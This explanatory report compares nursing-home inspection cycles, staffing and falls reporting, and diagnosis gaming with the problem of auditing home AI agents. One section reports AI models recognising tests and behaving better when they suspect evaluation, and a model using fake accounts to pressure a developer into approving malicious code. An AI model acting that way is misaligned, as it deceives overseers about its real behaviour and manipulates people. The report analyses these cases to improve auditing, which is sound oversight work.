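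If developers respond in the same way, the rule "the agent must ask before it spends more than $50" will change an agent's behaviour more reliably than "the agent must respect the user's wishes", although the second rule is closer to what people care about. An auditor should probably keep both, because an agent that starts asking about purchases over $50 may still be careless with someone's medical letters. But the second rule is likely to matter only if breaking it has consequences for the developer.

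### The slow cycle between visits

The months that Chen and Dillender treated as normal also follow a pattern. Gandhi and colleagues followed homes from one standard inspection to the next. The chance of an inspection in a given week, if none has happened yet, stays near zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply, and 74 percent of inspections come between weeks 40 and 60. Maggie Shi, a co-author who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, told the school (2026) that predictability turns inspections into "a countdown".

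To see how homes respond to inspections, Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures into a weekly index of effort. Seven describe staffing, such as hours per resident, registered nurse hours and weekend hours. The other two are the share of residents not physically restrained and the share not on antipsychotic drugs. The researchers weighted the measures using factor analysis, which identifies the movement the measures share and gives more weight to those that follow it closely. Total hours and weekend hours received the most weight, and restraints received almost none. One unit of the index is one standard deviation of the index within a home during the quiet middle of the inspection cycle.

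Effort jumps in the week of the inspection and then stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check on corrections. Staffing drops immediately after the last revisit. Effort then stays at its lowest level until the chance of another inspection begins to rise, and climbs with that chance until the next inspection. It climbs faster in states with shorter gaps between inspections, which is good evidence that homes are responding to the risk of inspection and not to the seasons or the budget year. For-profit homes respond more than nonprofit ones.

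Residents' survival follows the same pattern. In weeks when effort is one standard deviation higher, the death rate over the next four weeks is 5.4 percent lower. Effort varies by much less than one standard deviation over an inspection cycle, so no family could notice the difference in deaths at a single home. The difference adds up to hundreds of deaths only because so many people live in nursing homes.

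Gandhi and colleagues predicted each resident's survival from information recorded before admission. The prediction stayed flat throughout the cycle, which suggests that the curve doesn't come from homes having sicker residents in the middle of it. The pattern also held when they counted deaths over periods of up to a year. The link to staffing is less certain, because a manager who schedules more nurses before an inspection probably also pays more attention to hygiene and medicines, and the index can't separate these. Nearly all of the effect came from people in their first 90 days, many of them recovering from a hospital stay, while deaths among long-term residents hardly changed.

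### Why a steady risk produces more effort

Whether regulators should make the risk of inspection more even over time depends on how effort responds to that risk. Gandhi and colleagues found a concave relationship, in which each additional point of risk adds less effort than the one before. When the risk first rises, a manager may fill an empty weekend shift, which is cheap. By the time an inspection is likely any day, the home has taken the easy steps, and further improvement requires overtime or new staff.

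As an illustration, suppose that effort equals the square root of the weekly hazard. One regulator concentrates the risk, so the hazard is 0 in half the weeks and 0.2 in the other half. Average effort is

(√0 + √0.2) / 2 = (0 + 0.447) / 2 ≈ 0.22.

A second regulator keeps the hazard at 0.1 every week. The average risk is the same, but average effort is

√0.1 ≈ 0.32,

or about 40 percent more. With a straight-line relationship, both regulators would get the same effort. If the curve bent the other way, so that homes ignored small risks and reacted only to large ones, the first regulator would do better. The case for unpredictable inspections therefore rests on a measurement, and it could come out differently in another industry.

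The real gain is smaller than in the square-root example. To estimate it, Gandhi and colleagues built a model of a manager who decides each week how much effort to pay for. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and sudden changes cost extra, because a home can't hire and train nurses overnight. How well the home would do in an inspection depends on a stock of recent effort:

*s*(*w*) = 0.75 × *e*(*w*) + 0.25 × *s*(*w* − 1),

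where *e*(*w*) is the effort in week *w* after the last inspection. They estimated the weights from the data. About three-quarters of the stock comes from the current week, so hard work in the third month does almost nothing for an inspection in the twelfth. At the end of each week an inspection comes with the probability given by the hazard, and a home with a larger stock can expect fewer deficiencies. The manager weighs this week's cost against that possible benefit, now and in later weeks. The model reproduces the observed rise in effort closely.

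In the model, about 47 percent of the variation in quality consists of lasting differences between homes, and the rest is temporary. When a home is doing better or worse than its own average, half of that difference disappears in about 13 weeks. The regulator therefore learns a fair amount from an inspection about how the home is doing that month, but little that it didn't already know about how the home will be doing a year later.

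Gandhi and colleagues then simulated other inspection schedules. The table shows the lives saved each year compared with no inspections, and how much of the variation in quality the regulator can account for in an average week.

| Number of inspections | Timing | Lives saved per year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | As now | 886 | 56.3% |
| Current | Unpredictable (same hazard every week) | 978 | 54.8% |
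| Current | Fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more | As now | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more | Unpredictable | 1,225 | 56.8% |
| 25% fewer | Unpredictable | 735 | 52.8% |

Making the timing of inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year without adding any inspections, about as many as inspecting 10 percent more often would. Extra inspections also save slightly more lives when their timing is unpredictable. A 25 percent increase saves 247 lives with unpredictable timing and 226 with the current timing. The paper's introduction gives this advantage as 50 percent, but the paper's figures don't support that.

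Nobody has tried such a schedule in nursing homes, and the simulation assumes that managers would understand the new odds and respond to them as they do to the old ones. Gandhi and colleagues give a range of 88 to 96 for the 92 lives, but this covers only the uncertainty in their estimates, not the chance that the model is wrong. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because the concave relationship appears in the raw data.

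The drop in information from 56.3 to 54.8 percent is larger than it looks because, in the model, the regulator already knows the lasting differences between homes, which account for about 47 of those points. Inspections add only the remaining 9.6 points, and unpredictable timing loses 1.5 of them, or about a sixth. This is probably a good trade for a regulator trying to keep residents alive, but it is a noticeable loss for a family that wants to know how a home is doing this spring.

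Fully unpredictable timing would also break the law. With an average gap of 53 weeks and the same hazard every week, the chance of going more than 65 weeks, or about 15 months, without an inspection is

(1 − 1/53)^65 ≈ 0.29.

Nearly 30 percent of homes would exceed the limit, and about 14 percent would wait more than two years for an inspection. States that keep to the limit can't vary their timing much, because for every inspection in week 20, they need about three in week 64 to bring the average back to 53 weeks. Congress presumably set the limit to stop states from neglecting homes, but the limit also makes inspections easy to predict. States would need more inspectors to inspect homes both earlier and less predictably.

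### Australia after Oakden

Until 2018, Australia's system was close to the fixed date in the table. Residential homes needed accreditation from a federal agency, usually for three years at a time, and the agency told them in advance when it would visit to decide on renewal.

The Oakden Older Persons Mental Health Service in Adelaide, which the South Australian government ran for people with severe dementia and mental illness, kept its accreditation under this system as late as 2016. That year the family of a resident, Bob Spriggs, complained about his injuries and treatment. The state's chief psychiatrist investigated and in April 2017 reported years of rough handling, heavy use of restraints and poor clinical care. The state closed the facility. The federal government asked Kate Carnell and Ron Paterson to review how it regulated aged care, and they recommended that the agency stop announcing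 these visits, which it did from July 2018.

In the American simulation, moving from a fixed date to the current US timing saves about 115 lives a year, which suggests that Australia was right to stop giving homes notice of audits. But homes still knew when their accreditation would expire, so managers could work out roughly when to expect the auditors. Notice was probably not the main failure at Oakden. The agency was already supposed to make at least one short unannounced visit to every home each year, but it took a family's complaint to expose the abuse. Australian auditors now see less preparation because they arrive without warning, but staff still know when they are in the home.

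### Test recognition in AI models

A care worker behaves differently during an inspection because an inspector is standing in the corridor. An AI agent can recognise a test without an inspector present, from clues in the test itself. For example, an invented household may have a week of emails but no earlier history.

Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties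 that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 43 and 96 percent figures are compatible because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Neither figure measures how often the model would suspect a test while handling an ordinary grocery order.

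Auditors can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic said that the later Mythos 5 also recognized tests at significant rates and didn't always say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic can look for signs of this inside its models, but an outside auditor with an ordinary subscription would see only good behavior.

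How much this matters depends on what the model does differently. Suppose that an agent fails in a share *p* of ordinary tasks, recognizes a share *r* of test tasks, and fails in a share *q* of those it recognizes. If it treats the remaining test tasks like ordinary ones, the auditor will measure a failure rate of

(1 − *r*) × *p* + *r* × *q*.

If recognition changes nothing, *q* equals *p* and the audit is accurate. If the agent never fails when it recognizes a test, *q* is zero. The true failure rate is then 1.75 times the measured one when *r* is 43 percent, and 25 times when *r* is 96 percent. The second figure is a worst case, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving perfectly as a result. But the range is so wide that knowing how often a model recognizes tests is of little use without knowing how recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic's assessment estimates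 neither the direction nor the size of this effect, which is cheema's main complaint about it and a fair one. Recognition could even make a model more careless, if it treats the money in a test as imaginary. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. That is the right goal, but an auditor would have to measure how close Claude comes to it.

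During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. If experts with much better access than an auditor can't agree on the cause, an auditor who sees an agent improve from one year's test to the next shouldn't assume that it improved as much in households.

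### What a surprise date can and can't do for AI audits

Test recognition resembles the nursing home surge in that the overseer sees behavior that may be better than usual and has trouble telling by how much. However, the two problems have different causes and remedies.

A nursing home has to pay for the extra staff it brings in around an inspection, and extra shifts are hard to fill. These limits are probably one reason why bad homes still look worse than good ones during an inspection. A model can act more carefully in a test with almost no extra effort, so a bad agent need not look worse than a good one. Suppose that agent A fails in 4 percent of ordinary tasks, recognizes half of its tests and never fails in those, while agent B fails in 3 percent of ordinary tasks and recognizes no tests. The auditor will measure 2 percent for A and 3 percent for B, and will recommend the worse agent.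 Chen and Dillender's reassuring result about rankings may therefore not hold for AI agents. The Anthropic figures also suggest that newer models recognize tests more often, so comparing an old model with a new one is especially risky.

An inspector who arrives unannounced at a nursing home finds real residents and last night's charts. Surprise doesn't give an auditor of AI agents the same advantage when the test household is invented, because the model can recognize it as easily on an unannounced date as on an announced one.

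Random dates would still help with the developer, whose managers, like a nursing home's, have budgets and calendars. A developer that expected an audit could assign more people to check the agent's work or put off a risky update, then relax afterward. That would be the kind of cycle Gandhi and colleagues found. The same argument for keeping the risk of inspection steady would apply if developers' effort also rises by less and less as that risk increases, but nobody seems to have measured this.

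To deal with test recognition, auditors need evidence from tasks that aren't tests. They could adapt Chen and Dillender's daily comparison, which works because payroll records cover the days when no inspector was there. An auditor would compare the agent's results on test tasks with activity records from consenting households, matching the software version and the kind of task, such as refund requests of similar size. A lower failure rate in the tests would suggest a surge, though the test tasks could also have been easier. If the agent fails in 2 percent of test tasks and 4 percent of ordinary ones, the auditor needs roughly 1,100 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One household is unlikely to make that many refund requests, so the auditor would need to pool records from many households, which is feasible for an agent with millions of users.

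## Staffing records and what replaced the operator's own count

Regulators can't measure care directly, so they collect the daily staff hours that Chen and Dillender used. Payroll records show who worked, but nobody records how gently an aide turned a man in bed or how long a woman waited for help to the toilet. High staffing doesn't prove that residents received good care, but low staffing limits how much care they can get. If two aides look after 50 residents through an eight-hour night, the average resident can get at most about 19 minutes of an aide's time.

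### From a yearly form to daily payroll data

CMS used to take its staffing figures from a form that each nursing home filled in at its standard inspection. The form covered about two weeks, and CMS rarely audited it. The figures could be wrong if the home counted badly or dishonestly, or if those two weeks were unlike the rest of the year.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required homes to report staffing from payroll instead, which led to the Payroll Based Journal (PBJ). According to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*, mandatory reporting began in July 2016, and since November 2017 anyone has been able to download each home's daily nursing hours. CMS began using the PBJ in its star ratings in April 2018.

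CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) sets out how homes must count staff hours. The home gives every worker, including agency staff, a unique ID and reports the hours it paid that person to work each calendar day, with a code for the job. A shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. counts as one hour on the first day and seven on the second. The home must subtract half an hour for meals from each full shift, even if the nurse worked through the break. It must leave out vacation, training and work done off site, and it can't count a head-office nurse who comes to help it prepare for an inspection. Each quarter's data are due within 45 days, and the system accepts no late data.

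CMS also stopped relying on the home's own count of residents and now calculates the daily count from MDS assessments. The home fills those in too, but it has little reason to leave residents out because the assessments help determine how much it is paid.

### What the daily data showed

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) analyzed payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018 for 15,399 homes. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that 70 percent of the homes had reported more direct care staff on the old form than through the PBJ, and that the gap was widest at for-profit homes. KFF Health News also found lower staffing at seven in ten homes, and put the average decrease at 12 percent.

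Not all of that 12 percent was exaggeration. An industry representative said that comparing the two methods was like comparing Fahrenheit and Celsius, and this was partly right. A half-hour meal break is about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift, so a home that used to count paid breaks would report that much less time without any change in its staffing. Payroll data also leave out extra hours that salaried staff work without pay. The surge around inspections probably explains a few more points, and together these differences could account for most of the gap. The difference between for-profit and other homes may mean that incentives mattered too, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether homes counted dishonestly or carelessly. Either way, families had been comparing homes using figures that overstated staffing on an ordinary day.

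The daily data also showed how much staffing falls on weekends. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Stevenson works, the average drop per resident per day is 17 minutes for registered nurses, 9 for licensed practical nurses, who have less training, and 12 for aides. Its announcement describes these figures as weekend totals, but they must be drops from the weekday level, since aides average more than two hours per resident. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that registered nurse staffing was 38 percent lower on weekends, which is also a drop of 17 minutes, and that total staffing was about 17 percent lower.

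CMS estimates how many staff hours each home should need, based on a study of staff time and how much help its residents require. This expected level is not a legal requirement. Geng and colleagues found that 54 percent of homes reached it on fewer than one day in five, while 96 percent met the legal minimum of eight registered nurse hours a day on about 80 percent of days. A yearly average doesn't show how often a home falls short, or by how much.

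### Whether unstable staffing matters in itself

A home may be short of staff on many days because its average staffing is low or because its staffing varies from day to day. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues separated the two in *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, using data on 14,717 homes for 2017 to 2019. For each type of staff, they counted a day as below average if hours per resident were at least 20 percent under the home's own average. They then tested whether the share of such days predicted 12 measures of quality, such as inspection results, pressure sores and emergency department visits, after adjusting for average staffing and the mix of residents.

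More low-staffing days were associated with worse quality on 10 of the 12 measures for licensed practical nurses and on 9 for aides, but there was no significant association on any measure for registered nurses. Registered nurses had low-staffing days 30 percent of the time on average, and weekends make up 29 percent of the week, so most of those days were probably ordinary weekends. Nearly every home has low registered nurse staffing on weekends, so the measure may do little to distinguish homes, and the result doesn't show that a missing registered nurse is harmless.

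The associations are also small. If one home has 11 percentage points more low days for licensed practical nurses than another, a typical difference, the coefficient implies that about 0.2 percentage points more of its long-stay residents will need increasing help with daily activities. The average share is about 15 percent. Bad management could also cause both the unstable schedule and the worse care. The finding still justifies publishing the low days next to average staffing, because the PBJ already contains them.

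### The six measures in the staffing rating

Since July 2022, CMS has based the staffing stars on six measures:

- total nursing hours per resident per day, including aides
- registered nurse hours per resident per day
- total nursing hours per resident per day on weekends
- the share of nursing staff who left within a year
- the share of registered nurses who left within a year
- the number of administrators who left within a year

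A home earns points on each measure, and the total determines its stars. CMS adjusts the three measures of hours for residents' needs by dividing the hours a home reported by the hours it should need and multiplying by the national average. If a home reports 3.6 hours, should need 4.0, and the national average is 3.8, its adjusted figure is

3.6 / 4.0 × 3.8 = 3.42.

The weekend measure covers the largest regular drop in staffing that Geng and colleagues found. No measure counts irregular low days, so a home that is badly short of aides every other Tuesday can get the same star rating as one with steady staffing.

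CMS calculates turnover from the worker IDs in six quarters of data. If a home changes its payroll software and gives everyone a new ID, its whole staff will appear to have quit unless it links the old IDs to the new ones. CMS used to drop the administrator measure from a home's rating when the data were implausible, for example when five or more people appeared as administrators on several days. A home that had lost three administrators in a year might therefore have scored better with bad data than with good data. Since April 2024, a home that submits no staffing data or erroneous data gets the lowest possible score on the affected turnover measures. This rule is better because it removes any reward for submitting bad data.

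Thresholds have been harder to get right. In 2018 CMS began giving a one-star staffing rating to any home that reported at least seven days in a quarter with no registered nurse. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office for CMS's parent department, found that 27 percent fewer homes then reported such days, while 7 percent more reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours. The office read this as an overall improvement, and some nurse time is better than none. But the shift also suggests that some homes did just enough to avoid the penalty.

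HHS OIG's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes* reports that CMS alerts state inspectors to homes that had days with zero registered nurse hours, but not to homes that had days with only one or seven hours. OIG asked CMS to report every apparent violation of the eight-hour rule. CMS disagreed, although the data are already in its system and the change would take little extra work.

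### What payroll records still miss

Payroll is better evidence than the old form because homes keep it for another purpose, paying staff. An invented hour costs the home wages and taxes, and a worker will usually notice if a real hour is missing. But someone at the home still has to type the payroll data into PBJ or upload it as a file, and may make mistakes doing so.

In June 2026, HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* reported a check of registered nurse hours for March 2024. Of 100 sampled items, 45 included hours that the homes' records didn't support, and homes supplied no records for another two. The office estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 unsupported hours for about 53,000 nurses, which was 42 percent of the nurses but 5 percent of the hours. That is about 18 hours per affected nurse, or roughly two shifts in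 the month. LeadingAge lists errors ranging from meal breaks and training to hours that nobody worked, and some homes left out hours that staff did work.

The errors are frequent but small on average. Five percent of registered nurse time is about two minutes per resident per day, far less than the 17-minute weekend drop. But a national sample of 100 can't show which homes are much worse than average. CMS also doesn't require its PBJ auditor to check whether homes corrected the errors it found earlier. For years, CMS's software accepted entries above the manual's limit of 22.5 hours per person per day. It began enforcing the limit only in April 2026, and until August a home could still exceed it by splitting one person's hours between two IDs.

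Comparing a submission with payroll won't help if the payroll is false. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) relays allegations of payroll falsification at homes affiliated with Ensign, a large US operator. So far these are only allegations, made to the news outlet Hunterbrook by caregivers, former employees and residents. To test such a claim, an auditor would need evidence from outside the payroll office, such as door records or interviews with the people supposedly on shift.

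Even accurate payroll doesn't show what workers did during their paid hours. Homes report each worker by primary role, so an aide who spends part of a shift helping out elsewhere usually still counts as an aide. If aides also regularly cook and clean, the home must subtract that time using a "reasonable methodology", which in practice means its own estimate. CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2018) defends the fixed half-hour meal deduction on the ground that payroll can't show how much of a break someone spent working, but payroll can't show how they spent the rest of the shift either.

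### Minimum staffing in the United States and Australia

Once CMS could measure daily staffing, it tried to require more staff. According to GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*, the 2024 rule called for a registered nurse on site at all times and, for each resident each day, at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses, 2.45 from aides and 3.48 from nursing staff in total. Aides averaged 2.20 hours in Mukamel and colleagues' data, so even an average home in those years would have had to add about 15 minutes of aide time per resident a day.

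The rule never took full effect. *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a federal judge in Texas struck down the round-the-clock requirement as beyond CMS's authority, and that the agency didn't appeal. In 2025 Congress barred enforcement of the staffing standards until September 30, 2034, and that December CMS (2025) repealed them. The older requirement of eight registered nurse hours a day remains. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff, 2026), a partisan report, cites a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. That projection depends on whether homes could have found the staff, which operators had long said they couldn't. The repeal left the PBJ in place, so the United States still collects detailed staffing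 data even though it requires little staffing.

Australia kept its minimum. Since October 2024, its residential homes have had to provide an average of 215 "care minutes" per resident per day, including 44 from a registered nurse, with each home's target adjusted for its residents' needs. The repealed American minimum was 209 minutes, including 33 from a registered nurse. Australian operators report their own minutes in quarterly financial returns, and the figures are used in the star ratings. The health department checks some returns against homes' records and has found errors in what they counted. Unions have complained that some operators gave care workers cleaning and laundry to do and still counted the time as care. Payroll records alone can't settle that complaint, because they would show the same worker, shift and wage either way. The government has since tied some homes' funding to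 the targets and brought in outside auditors to check yearly statements of care minutes. The auditors are a sensible addition, since operators now have more to gain from overstating their minutes.

### Supervision inputs for home AI agents

An auditor can't use staff hours to measure most of what a home AI agent does, because software doesn't work shifts. But some inputs vary from day to day and plausibly affect how well the agent treats a household. One is the model version that handled a task, which matters as much as the nurse on duty does in a care home. OpenAI now routes its agents' tasks among several models, so two users can make the same request on the same evening and get different models. Another is whether the safety checks were on, such as the separate program that screens what Meta's Muse sends to the internet. The rest are people, namely the remote operators who take control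 of a robot when it gets stuck and the incident reviewers who read reports of harm and decide how to respond.

Experience with the Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) suggests that auditors of AI agents could look for records that exist for some other reason and that someone outside the company would dispute if they were false. For example, a supplier will object to an underpaid bill, and a contractor's staff will notice missing wages.

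| Input | Record made for another purpose | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Model version that handled a task | The supplier's bill, if the developer rents the model from another company | Everything, if the developer runs its own model on its own machines |
| Safety checks switched on | Computing bills, if the checks run separately on rented machines | Which actions the checks covered, and how strict they were |
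| Remote operators on duty | Payroll or a contractor's invoices | Which robots they controlled, and for how long |
| Incident reviewers on duty | Payroll or a contractor's invoices | How many reports they read, and how carefully |
| Households served | Subscription payments through banks and app stores | The number of free accounts, and how many households really use the agent |

The inputs that concern people are the easiest to verify. The model version and the safety checks matter more, but at the largest developers an auditor would have to verify them almost entirely from internal logs, which are weak evidence unless the developer can't alter them afterward. A bill between divisions of the same company doesn't help much, because nobody loses money if it is wrong.

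Payroll can also test what a developer says about its product. Suppose that a company has 5,000 robots in homes and says that each needs about four minutes of human control a day. Its payroll shows 600 remote operators, who each work 37.5 hours a week after breaks. That is 22,500 hours a week, or enough for

22,500 × 60 / (5,000 × 7) ≈ 39 minutes

per robot per day. Either the operators spend most of their time waiting or the robots need far more help than the company admits. The auditor would still have to find out which, but could ask the question without seeing inside a single home.

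Averages would mislead here as they do in nursing homes. A developer with 100 incident reviewers and a million households can truthfully report one reviewer for every 10,000 households. If only two reviewers work on Sunday nights, the ratio is then one to 500,000, and an old man whose agent has stopped passing on his calls for help may have to wait until Monday. Auditors should therefore ask for the reviewer hours worked on each shift and publish the lowest figures. If a rule required at least one reviewer to be on duty at all times, developers would probably schedule only one. Missing records should get the worst score, as they now do for nursing home turnover, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to lose the logs from a bad week.

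Counting staff in nursing homes is worthwhile partly because many studies link staffing to residents' health. Nobody seems to have shown that agents with more incident reviewers or stricter safety checks do less harm in households. A developer could also employ hundreds of reviewers because its agent often goes wrong. Until someone measures the relationship, an auditor should use figures on reviewers and checks to verify a developer's claims and decide where to look more closely, but shouldn't award points for them.

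## Self-reported outcomes and how outside records expose gaps

Staffing data can't show whether residents were harmed. For that, CMS relies largely on the Minimum Data Set (MDS), which staff at the home fill in. A resident whose fall is missing from the MDS will probably never find out, unlike an aide whose hours are missing from the payroll.

### How a fall becomes a published rate

Suppose a woman who has lived in a nursing home for two years falls in her bathroom, breaks her hip and is admitted to the hospital. Under the rules described in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the home must complete a discharge assessment within 14 days and send it to CMS within another 14. In the assessment, the home must report whether she has fallen since her last assessment and how many of her falls caused no injury, a lesser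 injury or a major injury. A major injury is a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a closed head injury with altered consciousness, or bleeding under the skull.

CMS then calculates the share of the home's long-stay residents, those who have been there for at least 101 days, who had one or more falls with major injury. The national average was 3.4 percent in the year to June 2023. The woman's fall can drop out of that figure at any of these steps:

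| Step | How the fall can get lost |
|---|---|
| Staff learn of the fall | Nobody saw it, and she can't explain what happened. |
| Staff write it in her chart | The night aide tells the day shift, but nobody writes it down. |
| Staff judge the injury | She seems only bruised when she leaves, and the hospital finds the fracture. The home should then correct its assessment, but may not. |
| A nurse completes the assessment | The nurse works from an incomplete chart, misreads the definition or leaves the fall out on purpose. |
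| CMS calculates the rate | She had already had one such fall, and the measure counts her only once. |

If she had been there for only three weeks, her fall would have counted in a separate measure, which doesn't affect the star rating. That measure leaves out stays paid for by Medicaid or private Medicare Advantage plans, so some residents' falls count in neither measure.

Nearly all of these mistakes lower the reported rate, because staff can easily forget to record a fall but will rarely record one that never happened.

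### The falls that hospitals billed for

The inspector general's office started instead with Medicare hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 and picked out admissions coded for both a fall and a major injury. It then looked for a nursing home discharge assessment dated within a day of each admission. This gave 42,236 falls among residents of 12,549 homes. In 18,369 of these cases, or 43 percent, the assessment recorded no fall with major injury.

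In *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026), which covers a slightly larger group of 42,864 falls, the HHS Office of Inspector General reports that 1,911 people died during the hospital stay that followed.

For-profit homes failed to report 45 percent of the falls, nonprofits 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent. The rate varied much more between states, from 21 percent in South Dakota to 61 percent in California and 64 percent in Washington, DC. Rural homes failed to report 31 percent and other homes 48 percent.

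Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls, which is the most damaging result for the published measure. Homes with published rates of 2 percent or less failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims, compared with about a third for homes with rates of 5 percent or more. One large five-star home in New York had 13 of these falls but reported three, and its published rate was 1.3 percent.

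Suppose that 6 percent of the long-stay residents in each of two homes have a fall with major injury. If one home reports a third of these falls and the other reports two-thirds, their published rates will be about 2 and 4 percent. A family comparing these rates will prefer the first home, even though it is no safer and keeps worse records.

The office concluded that low published rates probably come from missing reports and not from fewer falls. That goes somewhat further than the comparison allows. The homes averaged only 3.4 of these falls each, and a home with three falls that had a 57 percent chance of reporting each one would report none of them about 8 percent of the time. So even if all homes are equally careless about reporting, ranking them by published rate will put some at the top because they happened to miss more of their falls. But low-rate homes may also have fewer falls,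 and settling this would require comparing each home's published rate with a rate calculated from hospital claims. Families can't tell a safe home from one that doesn't report its falls, and star ratings don't help, since five-star homes failed to report 45 percent of the falls and one-star homes 43 percent.

The 43 percent also overstates the error in the rate used in the star ratings. Homes did not report 54 percent of falls among people who had been there 100 days or less, but the figure was 27 percent among long-stay residents. If homes missed the same 27 percent of all long-stay falls with major injury, the true national rate would be about 3.4 / 0.73 ≈ 4.7 percent. This is a rough estimate because the measure also includes falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay, which the study couldn't check.

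### Falls in private homes

Medicare also pays agencies to send nurses and therapists to people's homes. When a patient is hospitalized, the agency must file an assessment that includes any falls. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) applied much the same method to the year ending in June 2021. Of the 39,900 falls with major injury for which agencies had filed an assessment, they failed to report 55 percent. The office found no assessment for another 5,757 falls, and counting those as unreported raises the figure to 61 percent.

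Agencies with low published fall rates had missed 78 percent of the falls, compared with 43 percent for agencies with high rates. Agencies also missed more falls among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients (64 to 66 percent) than among White patients (54 percent), and the study doesn't explain why.

The privacy of the home may not explain why home health agencies missed 55 percent of falls and nursing homes missed 43 percent. An agency's nurse may visit for an hour twice a week, so nobody from the agency is likely to see a fall. But nursing homes have staff in the building day and night, and they still missed 54 percent of falls among their short-stay residents. In both settings, the operator had also filed an assessment for the hospital trip, so it knew the patient had gone to the hospital and could have asked why. Privacy probably matters more for falls that never lead to a hospital stay,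 which neither study could measure.

How long the operator has known the patient may matter more than the setting. A long-stay resident usually returns from the hospital to the same nursing home with papers that mention the fracture, but someone recovering from surgery may go elsewhere. The agencies also had less practice reporting falls, because CMS had required it only since 2019, and the study year was during the pandemic.

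Much of the underreporting seems to have more ordinary causes than operators hiding falls to protect their star ratings. Falls among long-stay residents counted toward a nursing home's star rating, yet these were the least likely to go unreported. Falls among short-stay residents and home patients didn't count toward any star rating, and operators failed to report over half of them. Long-stay residents differ from the other two groups in other ways, so this comparison can't rule out concealment.

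### How a diagnosis removed residents from a measure

The measure of antipsychotic drugs gives much stronger evidence of deliberate gaming. These drugs treat illnesses such as schizophrenia, but they also sedate people, and some nursing homes have used them to control residents with dementia. The US drug regulator has not approved them for dementia and requires them to carry its most serious warning because they raise the risk of death in older people with dementia.

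In 2012 the federal government began tracking the share of each home's residents who took antipsychotics, and that share could affect the home's rating, according to Fortune (2023). The measure reasonably left out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs can be a proper treatment, but it relied on the home to report the diagnosis.

Suppose that a home has 100 residents and gives antipsychotics to 20 of them, so its rate is 20 percent. If it records schizophrenia for 10 of those 20, they leave the calculation altogether, and the rate becomes

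10 / 90 ≈ 11 percent.

The home has nearly halved its rate without changing a single prescription.

Less than 1 percent of the population has schizophrenia, and its symptoms usually appear in the teens or early adulthood, so new cases among 80-year-olds should be very rare. Yet a government report found that diagnoses without supporting evidence increased, and that relatively few nursing homes accounted for many of them in 2019. A 2021 *New York Times* investigation also documented unsupported diagnoses.

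In January 2023 CMS began asking selected homes for the records behind their schizophrenia diagnoses. If it found a pattern of false coding, it cut the home's quality-measure rating to one star. A home that admitted the problem before its audit began could get a lighter penalty. Katie Smith Sloan, head of the operators' association LeadingAge, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that homes had trained staff in other ways of helping residents and deserved much of the credit for progress since 2012. Some of the progress was probably real, but the old measure couldn't show how much, because it fell both when homes stopped giving the drugs and when they added diagnoses.

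The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*, published in March 2026, uses evidence from 40 CMS inspections to describe how this worked inside homes. Becker's Behavioral Health's *HHS watchdog flags antipsychotic misuse in nursing homes* reports that some homes added diagnoses to remove residents from the measure, and that medical directors made inappropriate diagnoses to justify the drugs. LeadingAge notes that the inspections date from 2018 to 2021 and focused on schizophrenia and dementia. They are therefore good evidence of how homes did this, but not of how common it was.

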